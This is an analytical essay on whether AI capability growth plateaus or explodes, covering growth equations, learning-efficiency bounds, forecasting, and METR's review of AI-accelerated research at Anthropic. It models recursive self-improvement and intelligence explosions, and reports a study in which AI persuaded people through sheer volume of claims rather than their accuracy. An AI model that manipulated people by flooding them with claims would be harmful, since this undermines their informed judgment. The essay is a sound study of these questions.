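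In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), the researcher Hector Zenil defines superintelligence as flawless abstraction, plus prediction wherever it is possible. By this definition, a superintelligence is at the ceiling of intelligence. It couldn't forecast next month's thunderstorms, but it could presumably predict many things that people can't.

The economist Noah Smith discusses the same limit in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, on his blog Noahpinion. He quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who thinks that most of what matters emerges from complex systems and that a smarter reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts but can't produce new ones. A reader of Noahpinion points out that controlling a system doesn't require a deep understanding of it. Most machines respond to deviations with simple rules, as a thermostat does, and a faster mind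 could respond sooner. Unpredictability also affects both sides in a conflict. Better poker players win in the long run even though none of them can predict the next card.

### Hartmann's factor of ten

Hartmann accepts that the real question is when growth will flatten, and answers that it will flatten once AI reaches our level of knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". Besides hardware and unpredictability, his reasons include limits to algorithms, training data and scientific progress.

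He argues that AI models need exponentially more data to improve steadily. If developers have already used a tenth of all books and web pages, using the rest would increase their data only tenfold. After that, an AI would have to produce new knowledge, which requires slow experiments. A person with an IQ of 150 who grew up in the rainforest would become very good at identifying plants but wouldn't suddenly discover quantum physics.

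In the comments, Thomas Larsen replies that such scaling laws apply only to particular algorithms. People learn from far less data than AI models do, so more efficient algorithms must be possible. Hartmann answers that evolution may have pre-programmed the brain, though he concedes that his argument about algorithms is his weakest. Larsen agrees that growth will follow an S-curve but expects it to level off far above human intelligence.

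Some knowledge doesn't require experiments. A computer can check a formal proof, so an AI can practise mathematics much as AlphaGo Zero practised Go. According to Smith, an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem. Discoveries can also come from combining published findings. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers described what fish oil does to the blood, and another set described the blood of patients with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation in the fingers. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, although no paper had connected it to the syndrome.

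Hartmann's "magnitude" also has no unit, but his conclusion is clearer. He thinks the upper limit is probably a very intelligent person who keeps all human knowledge in their head. No such person has ever lived, and an AI that matched this description would arguably be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

### Chollet's ball

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) treats intelligence as learning efficiency. In March 2026, he applied this idea to superintelligence in a series of posts quoted by Noahpinion. He wrote that intelligence is a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, because once the ball is round enough, further improvement is marginal. Chollet thinks that smart individuals aren't quite at the bound yet.

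Roundness has such a bound. One can measure a solid's roundness by dividing the surface area of a ball of the same volume by the solid's own surface area. A cube scores 0.81, a regular solid with 20 faces scores 0.94, and a ball scores 1. Adding more faces to the 20-sided solid can therefore raise its roundness by at most 0.06.

Some algorithms are this close to a bound. Bubble sort, a simple method, can need 500 billion comparisons to put a million items in order. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, never needs more than about 19 million. Mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparing items can guarantee fewer than about 18.5 million, so a superintelligence could reduce merge sort's maximum by less than 3 per cent.

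To show that humans are close to the bound on intelligence, Chollet would need to know the bound and the human score on the same scale. Nobody has calculated either. The best available evidence is that people learn a lot from few examples. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* cites a human score of about 85 per cent on Chollet's ARC puzzles. But those puzzles suit what people already know, and 100 per cent is only the test's maximum, not the bound on intelligence. People also learn better from little data than today's AI models do, but this shows only that the models are further from the bound than people are. Chollet's definition divides by prior knowledge, so people would score lower on it if Hartmann is right that evolution pre-programmed the brain.

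Towell cites the "no free lunch" theorem to object that no algorithm is best at every problem, so the human mind can be close to optimal only for the problems our ancestors faced. A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* notes that such results matter only if all possible data are equally likely, which doesn't seem to be true of our universe. A learner could therefore be better than humans at nearly every problem that actually occurs. Towell is still right that one has to specify the range of problems before calling a mind nearly optimal.

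### Speed, working memory and copies

Even if Chollet is right about learning efficiency, machines could still outperform people because they think faster and remember more. Chollet replies that people can mostly get these advantages from external tools.

A notebook adds storage, but Towell argues that it doesn't increase the number of things a person can consider at once, which is about seven. Someone who writes down 500 variables still has to relate them a few at a time, and there are 124,750 pairs and over 20 million groups of three. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on interactions among hundreds or thousands of its parts, and scientists worked on predicting it for decades before AlphaFold succeeded.

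Chollet could answer that AlphaFold counts as a human tool because people built it. But if "humans with tools" includes any AI that humans have built, no AI could surpass us, however much more capable it was than an unaided person. AlphaFold also learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, which supports Sosin's view that reasoning needs new facts.

Speed is even harder for people to borrow from machines. Larsen notes that neurons fire about 1 to 100 times a second, while computers run much faster. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an AI model can do in half an hour the research that would take a professional forecaster a week, which is about 80 times as fast, assuming a 40-hour week. A person can delegate the research to the AI but can't think through the results 80 times as fast.

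AIs can also be copied. Second Thoughts notes that a human team that depends on one expert has to wait for that person, while a team of AIs could duplicate the one with the expertise it needs. In the full version of his essay, republished by Asia Times, Smith argues that copying could transform the economy even if no AI were much smarter than an individual human. He also suggests that some regularities in nature may be too complex for people to grasp or explain to each other, but not for an AI that can work with all the data at once. Human language seems to be an example, since AI models handle it well although linguists never found simple laws for it. Economics and turbulence might have such regularities too, but that is speculation.

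### Persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real-world tasks resemble chess, where human limitations left machines a lot of room to do better. In many other tasks, they think, most of the remaining error is unavoidable and people are already close to the limit. They made this claim testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

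In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

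| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points above control | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. 43 of them were also coached, spending another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. The highest of 318 estimates for individual persuaders was still four points below the AI's average.

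In a fourth experiment, participants were offered £1 and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person over the control group, while the AI increased them by 21 pence.

The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

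So trained humans were well below the limit of persuasion by text. The tie at equal length and speed fits Chollet's view that the machines' advantages lie outside intelligence, but a notebook would not have let the debaters write 294 words in an instant. The experiment is only a partial test of what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, because participants gave up nothing by agreeing with a policy and at most £1 by donating. They were also volunteers chatting with strangers. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the effect on donations had disappeared for both.

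### Forecasting

In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with humans third and fourth.

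These results are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor than they appear. If people are close to the limit set by unavoidable error, AI should catch up with the best of them and then stop improving, so parity is what we would expect to see when it catches up. Telling the Future, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, calls the tournaments "exhibition results" and explains that parity here means the AI and human results are statistically indistinguishable.

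Forecasters near the limit are hard to tell apart. A common score for a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the best estimate anyone could make from the available information is *q*, a forecaster who says *p* can expect a score of

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup>

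The first term is the unavoidable error, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. If *q* is 70 per cent, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, and one who says 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.22. The difference would stand out clearly from chance only after about 340 independent questions like this one. A single cup can't show whether the winner is slightly better than the best humans or was lucky.

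The unavoidable error also depends on what the forecaster knows. New information can move *q* from 70 per cent to 95 per cent, which reduces the first term from 0.21 to 0.05. The startup Mantic gives its AI specialised datasets that ordinary models can't easily access. Forecasters also differ widely in how much they can learn from the news. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead. The limit on accuracy is therefore well above the level of ordinary forecasters, and it may be above that of superforecasters too.

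Telling the Future suggests that AI is not near its ceiling, because some of its flaws, such as failing to open certain web pages, should be easy to fix. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts also said that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The best test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is whether AI's lead on ordinary questions keeps growing after it passes the best human teams.

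### What a small gain in accuracy is worth

Even if there is little room to improve the accuracy of forecasts, a small improvement can have large effects. Suppose a prediction market sells contracts for 60 cents that pay a dollar if an event happens, and the best possible estimate of its chance is 70 per cent. A bettor who knows this has a forecasting score only 0.01 better than the market's, but she expects a profit of 10 cents on every 60 she bets. If she finds 100 such bets in a row, stakes a quarter of her money on each and wins 70, she multiplies her money almost ninefold.

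A developer at Preseen reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, though Preseen did not finish in the top five of the September cup. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions another founder who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25 per cent. Such stories over-represent winners, and FutureSearch, which came fifth in the cup, had made 6 per cent on Kalshi since June. Profits also depend on forecasting better than other traders. Preseen's co-founder said in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems would soon dominate these markets, which would leave less money for any one of them.

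Small gains can also compound within a project. In the example from Second Thoughts, a weaker programmer whose plan has twice as many steps, and who takes twice as long on each step, needs four times as long overall. The difference would grow with more levels of planning.

Other work gains little from better thinking. Kelly rejects the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress, which he calls "thinkism". He argues that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading the literature, and that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. If thinking takes up half of a research project's time and experiments the other half, infinitely fast thinking would only double the project's speed. If thinking takes up 99 per cent of the time, the project could go up to 100 times as fast.

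But this calculation assumes that a smarter researcher would run the same experiments. One who chose better experiments would need fewer, and nobody knows how many of today's experiments a much smarter researcher could skip. Second Thoughts leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at developing AI.

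## Equations for growth past the human level

If a more capable AI is also faster at developing AI, its gains feed back into its own growth. Modellers usually describe this feedback with the equation from the first section,

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*p*</sup>

and much of their disagreement is about whether *p* is above or below 1.

### Solutions for different exponents

Dividing both sides by *A*<sup>*p*</sup> and integrating from a starting level *A*<sub>0</sub> gives, for any *p* other than 1,

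*A*<sup>1−*p*</sup> = *A*<sub>0</sub><sup>1−*p*</sup> + (1 − *p*)*kt*

If *p* is below 1, the right-hand side keeps rising, and *A* grows as a power of time. With *p* = 0.5, for example, the square root of *A* rises at a constant speed, so *A* eventually grows like *t*<sup>2</sup>. If *p* is exactly 1, the solution is the exponential *A*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*kt*</sup>. If *p* is above 1, the right-hand side falls and reaches zero at

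*t*\* = 1/((*p* − 1)*kA*<sub>0</sub><sup>*p*−1</sup>)

The exponent 1 − *p* is now negative, so the left-hand side can be zero only if *A* is infinite, which makes *t*\* the blow-up date. Since *kA*<sub>0</sub><sup>*p*−1</sup> is the initial growth rate, the date depends only on that rate and on how far *p* is above 1.

The table starts every curve at 1 with the same initial growth rate (*k* = 1 per year).

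| Year | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 12 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 30 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 36 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

After one year, the curves for *p* = 0.9 and *p* = 1.1 differ by about 10%. After nine years, they differ by a factor of 16 million. A small error in estimating *p* can therefore greatly change a long-term forecast.

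### Where the exponent comes from

Many recent models borrow a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* the number of researchers and *δ* their productivity. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some work. The exponent *β* is positive, because people find the easy ideas first. If the number of researchers stays constant, *p* equals 1 − *β*, and technology grows more slowly than exponentially.

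In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which appeared in August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord explains how AI researchers change this result. The amount of AI labour is the available computing power *C* times the efficiency *A* with which AI uses it. Replacing *L* with *CA* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>1+*λ*−*β*</sup>

If *C* is fixed, *p* equals 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is therefore faster than exponential if *λ* is larger than *β*.

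Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.3. When *A* doubles, the AI labour force doubles too, which multiplies research output by 1.41. But ideas are now harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 0.81. Together, these effects multiply the growth rate by 1.15, so *A* grows faster after each doubling. If *β* were 0.7, the combined factor would be 0.87, and each doubling would take longer than the last.

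Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't show that *p* is below 1. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping Moore's law going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, or a little over four doublings. Over the same four decades or so, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. In Jones's formula, steady growth at these rates means that *λ* is about five times *β*. If chips could do all the research that improves chips, the feedback would easily outweigh the growing difficulty. But chips can't do all of that research, and the formula leaves out the factories needed to make them, which cost billions.

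Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will weaken the loop in AI research. It argues that adding agents and computing power produces more and more repetition, which would mean a low *λ*. It also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the argument that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder, which would mean a high *β*.

Another objection is that software improvements might depend heavily on computing power (*C*), which, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains, companies can't expand as quickly as they can write code. In the formula, more labour always helps, even with a fixed supply of chips. But if AI researchers have to wait for the results of experiments, doubling their number may add almost nothing. More efficient software would also mean that many experiments need less computing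 power, so the size of this bottleneck is an empirical question.

### What *A* measures in each model

In the model with AI labour, *A* measures computational efficiency, not intelligence. The model describes a growing population of AI researchers, each about as good as a human, and none of them has to become smarter. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". He regards it as a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

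The philosopher David Chalmers models intelligence itself in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His version of Good's argument assumes that an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every AI designs a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent, intelligence grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 generations. Chalmers acknowledges that the gains could shrink from one generation to the next, which is also the weak point of Good's argument. "10 per cent more intelligent" requires a ratio scale for intelligence, which nobody has. The growth is also per generation, so it is exponential over time only if every generation takes equally long.

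Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes time:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power here means the skilled effort that people and the AI put into improving the system, not the number of bits that Yudkowsky calls by the same name. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose the AI does nearly all the work, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, *p* is 1 and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, *p* is 0 and growth is linear. If recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles, *p* is 2 and growth is hyperbolic. The formula is compatible with all three, so we can't use it to predict which will happen until someone measures recalcitrance.

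Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden apply such a model to AI software in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), with *A* as the software's efficiency. They estimate how much faster software would improve once AI had taken over the research, how *λ* compares with *β*, and how far software is from its limits. They put that distance at 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates, which would be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of effective compute at Genewein and colleagues' pace of one order of magnitude a year. The returns to research fall as software approaches its limits, so growth that begins faster than exponential eventually slows, forming an S-curve. Davidson and Houlden guess that there is about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

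### Why exponential compute may produce linear capability

A conclusion about efficiency doesn't necessarily apply to capability. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports Davidson's estimate that capabilities could increase a thousandfold in one year. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* estimates that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently improved capabilities by "1 GPT", roughly the step from one numbered generation of OpenAI's models to the next. If Davidson's figure refers to effective compute, the increase in capability would be about one such step. That is a big step, but few people would call GPT-4 a thousand times as capable as GPT-3.

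Genewein and colleagues consider two possible relations between effective compute and capability. If capability is proportional to effective compute, both grow exponentially. If returns diminish so strongly that each further step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, then

capability = log<sub>10</sub>(effective compute)

If capability is the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000, capability rises from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3. Intermediate relations are also possible. If capability were the tenth root of effective compute, it would still grow exponentially, but by only 26 per cent a year.

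Taking the logarithm also greatly slows hyperbolic growth. Suppose effective compute starts at 1 and grows with *p* = 2 towards a blow-up in ten years. One second before the blow-up, it has reached about 300 million, but its logarithm is only 8.5. Ord notes that taking the logarithm can change whether growth is faster than exponential, but not whether the quantity goes to infinity by a finite date, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. If capability instead has a maximum that no amount of compute can exceed, effective compute could go to infinity while capability only approached that maximum. Ord suggests that this might happen in fields where AI can't check its own answers.

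The feedback itself can also have diminishing returns. According to a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), designing machines may plausibly resemble chess, where large increases in computing bring modest gains in strength. If the growth rate of intelligence in points per year is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, then after *T* years intelligence is roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. From year 10 to year 100, it would rise about 20-fold, compared with tenfold for a straight line. There would be no explosion, even though a smarter machine would always be a better designer, as Good assumed.

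### How long each round of improvement takes

The differential equation treats improvement as continuous, as if an AI became a better researcher at the very moment it made a discovery. In practice, a company has to train a new model before that model can help develop the next. Ord therefore also models improvement in rounds:

*A*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *A*<sub>*n*</sub> + *f*(*A*<sub>*n*</sub>)

where *f*(*A*<sub>*n*</sub>) is the gain from the next round. If *f*(*A*) is *A*<sup>2</sup> and *A* starts at 1, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. The number of digits roughly doubles each time, which is much faster than exponential growth. But if every round takes a year, *A* is finite on every date, because only a finite number of rounds have happened and each has added a finite amount. The differential equation with the same *f* would have reached infinity after one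 year.

*A* can reach infinity by a finite date only if the rounds get shorter. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. But if they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, they don't fit into any finite period, because these fractions add up to infinity. Ord proves that *A* reaches infinity in a finite time exactly when infinitely many rounds take a finite total time and produce an infinite total gain. If the rounds shrink fast enough, *A* does so even when each round adds a fixed amount.

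The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in 1985. Suppose that computers take two years to double in speed, and that AI researchers running on those computers do all the work of improving them. After each doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long, and computing speed would become infinite after four years.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI may need only seconds to redesign the software tools around a model, but better methods for a model's main training run take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades. He expects the fast loops to run out of improvements if the slow ones don't keep up.

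If generation times fall to a minimum and each round multiplies *A* by the same factor, growth becomes exponential again, at a faster rate. For example, if each round doubles *A* and the time per round shrinks from a year to a month, *A* goes from doubling every year to growing 4,096-fold in a year. Ord finds this outcome quite plausible. The curve would begin as an exponential at the pace of human research, steepen as AI shortened the rounds, become a faster exponential at machine speed, and then level off at a ceiling.

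A rising growth rate therefore does not guarantee a blow-up. If *A* grew by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 in the second, 30 in the third, and so on, it would outgrow every exponential but would never become infinite.

### How the ceiling affects the date of the slowdown

Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and would double every four months if nothing held it back, so *k* is about 2.08 per year. On a logistic curve, the inflection point comes after

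ln(*K*/*A*<sub>0</sub> − 1)/*k*

years. If the ceiling *K* is 10, the curve bends after about 13 months. If *K* is a million, it bends after about 6.6 years.

| Time | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 year | 8 | 4.7 | 8 |
| 2 years | 64 | 8.8 | 64 |
| 5 years | 32,768 | 10 | 31,700 |
| 7 years | 2.1 million | 10 | 677,000 |

Doubling a high ceiling delays the bend by only one doubling time, here four months. If an estimate of the ceiling is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the predicted bend is therefore off by 3.3 years. But growth observed in the first five years provides almost no evidence of whether the ceiling is a million or a billion.

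With hyperbolic growth, a higher ceiling takes hardly any longer to reach. Suppose *p* = 2 and the blow-up date is ten years away, as in the first section's table. *A* takes nine years to go from 1 to 10, and less than one more to go from 10 to a million. If the ceiling is a million and the hyperbola is accurate up to 100,000, it describes five of the six orders of magnitude between 1 and the ceiling. This is why Ord argues that a hyperbola that fits only briefly may still fit over a huge range of capabilities.

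In this example, though, *A* would have to rise from 1,000 to 100,000 in under four days, which is impossible if a round of improvement takes months. A minimum generation time would end the hyperbolic growth long before the ceiling did, and most of the growth would then be exponential.

### Successive S-curves

Growth can also continue past the ceiling of any one technology if a better one replaces it. Computer performance kept growing roughly exponentially as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors, although each older technology stopped improving much. Suppose one AI method levels off at a performance of 10, the next at 100 and the next at 1,000, with a new method taking over every year. Each method follows an S-curve, but the best available performance grows about tenfold a year.

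Exponential growth can last only if people or machines keep finding new methods at regular intervals and each method multiplies the performance ceiling. If each method adds 10 to the ceiling instead, performance goes from 10 to 20 to 30, which is linear growth. If each method multiplies the ceiling by ten but the methods arrive in years 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, performance reaches a million in year 32 instead of year 6. If the wait between methods halves each time, performance would approach infinity in a finite time, as in Solomonoff's model.

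Genewein and colleagues attribute the last decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency mostly to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. That makes the trend less dependent on any single discovery. But most of those changes improved large neural networks, so they may all face the same limit. Ord notes that even the best possible neural network might be far below the best intelligence achievable with the same computing power. Going further would then require a different kind of AI, and the steady trend is little help in predicting when someone will invent it.

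### The dispute about how strong the feedback is

Whether AI research can produce runaway growth depends mainly on *λ* and *β*, and researchers disagree about both. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from past data that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated all of AI research.

The futurist Ramez Naam disagrees. In a guest post on Noahpinion in September 2026, he estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. As an illustration, if each unit of improvement in AI led to a further 0.1 to 0.2 units, those gains would lead to still smaller ones, and the total would be only 1.11 to 1.25 units. At a strength of 1, each improvement would lead to another of the same size, and the process would continue indefinitely.

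Naam supports his view with OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks. Without human help, OpenAI's models completed 86 per cent of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the task length at which they succeeded 80 per cent of the time was about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. Naam compares this with the length the ECI would predict for METR's tasks, which is about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol (16 times OpenAI's figure) and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra (44 times). He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ.

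These figures are good evidence that AI can't yet do research alone, but they don't measure *λ* or *β*. A researcher who has to correct an AI every 15 minutes may still get twice as much done. Naam's stronger argument is that diminishing returns would remain even if AI did all the work.

His follow-up post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, concerns *λ*. In the experiments he reviews, adding more AI agents solves many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. Models that predict an explosion assume much larger gains. He concedes there are few such experiments. They also test something slightly different from *λ*, because a million AI researchers could run different experiments and combine the results instead of all working on the same hard problem.

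According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That is evidence for a positive *β*, but ideas also got harder to find in chip research, where the ratio was still favourable to an explosion. The rise in cost also depends on how progress is measured. If it is measured on an index that rises with the logarithm of effective compute, each point will cost more than the last even when efficiency is growing exponentially.

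The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes for the opposing view, expects AI to progress in AI research as it has in mathematics. In three years, AI models went from unreliable addition of four-digit numbers to solving a famous open problem. He thinks AI research also rewards persistence, because it contains many easy improvements that nobody has had time to look for. One weakness in the comparison is that a computer can check a proof quickly, whereas testing an idea for a better AI may require training a large model.

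METR (2026) took a less committed position in a July note on the economics of recursive self-improvement (Tom Cunningham and colleagues used the same title for a September paper). METR breaks the feedback into separate links and considers whether their combined strength is enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". The most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. The strengths of the links are multiplied together, so a fourfold uncertainty about this one makes the strength of the whole loop at least fourfold uncertain. METR describes several ways an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments, but doesn't rule out a substantial acceleration.

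### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from a report that METR published on 5 November 2026, after Anthropic invited it to examine internal data and interview staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

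METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration and guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI's additional help would have been about 1.2. AI would then have made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast.

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model gave a much higher figure. In informal polls, they estimated on average that AI made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. But the two figures needn't conflict. If AI made two-fifths of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company would work about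 1.6 times as fast overall.

The result has several weaknesses:

- AECI covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement in AI generally.
- Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.
- The acceleration is clearest in unreleased models. As thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out, someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress.
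- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusions.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He agreed that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by how much. METR takes no payment for such work, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that AI companies give it free access to their models.

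Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports another objection, that Anthropic's spending on computing seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because Anthropic can also spend money on experiments and on running AI researchers. But it means AI's help may have depended on a rapidly growing supply of chips, whereas the models of a software explosion assume that feedback would continue with a fixed supply.

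METR's report counts against Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration, at least inside one company. His claim that the loop is too weak to sustain itself could still be true, because AI can double the pace of research once without doubling it again. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident.

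A rough calculation shows that the same figures fit both a blow-up and steady exponential growth. Suppose that AECI rises with the logarithm of effective compute, which grew tenfold a year before October 2025. AECI has since risen 1.9 times as fast, so effective compute has grown about 80-fold in a year. If the higher level of *A* caused the faster growth, then 80<sup>*p*−1</sup> = 1.9, so *p* is about 1.15 and the blow-up date is roughly a year and a half away. If AI instead gave research a one-time boost, *p* is still 1 and effective compute will keep growing 80-fold a year. By April 2027, the pace would be about 2.8 times the old one in the first case and still 1.9 times in the second.

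## What the data on AI progress say about the curve

Early data are also bad at separating an exponential from a logistic curve, and a little algebra shows why.

### How little an early S-curve differs from an exponential

A logistic curve with ceiling *K*, growth rate *k* and inflection point at time *t*<sub>0</sub> is

*A* = *K*/(1 + e<sup>−*k*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>)

Long before *t*<sub>0</sub>, it nearly coincides with the exponential

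*E* = *K*e<sup>*k*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>

Dividing the first by the second gives

*A*/*E* = 1/(1 + e<sup>*k*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>) = 1 − *A*/*K*

The logistic curve is lower than its matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. It is 10 per cent lower at a tenth of the ceiling, and 50 per cent lower at the inflection point, which is half the ceiling. The table assumes an initial doubling time of four months.

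| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Doubling time at the current pace | Exponential divided by logistic a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months | 1.9 |
| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months | 3.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months | 9 |

METR's measurements are too imprecise to distinguish a logistic curve from an exponential one early on. In January 2026, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480 minutes. The top of that interval is about four times the bottom, so a logistic curve at its inflection point and an exponential curve twice as high could both pass through it.

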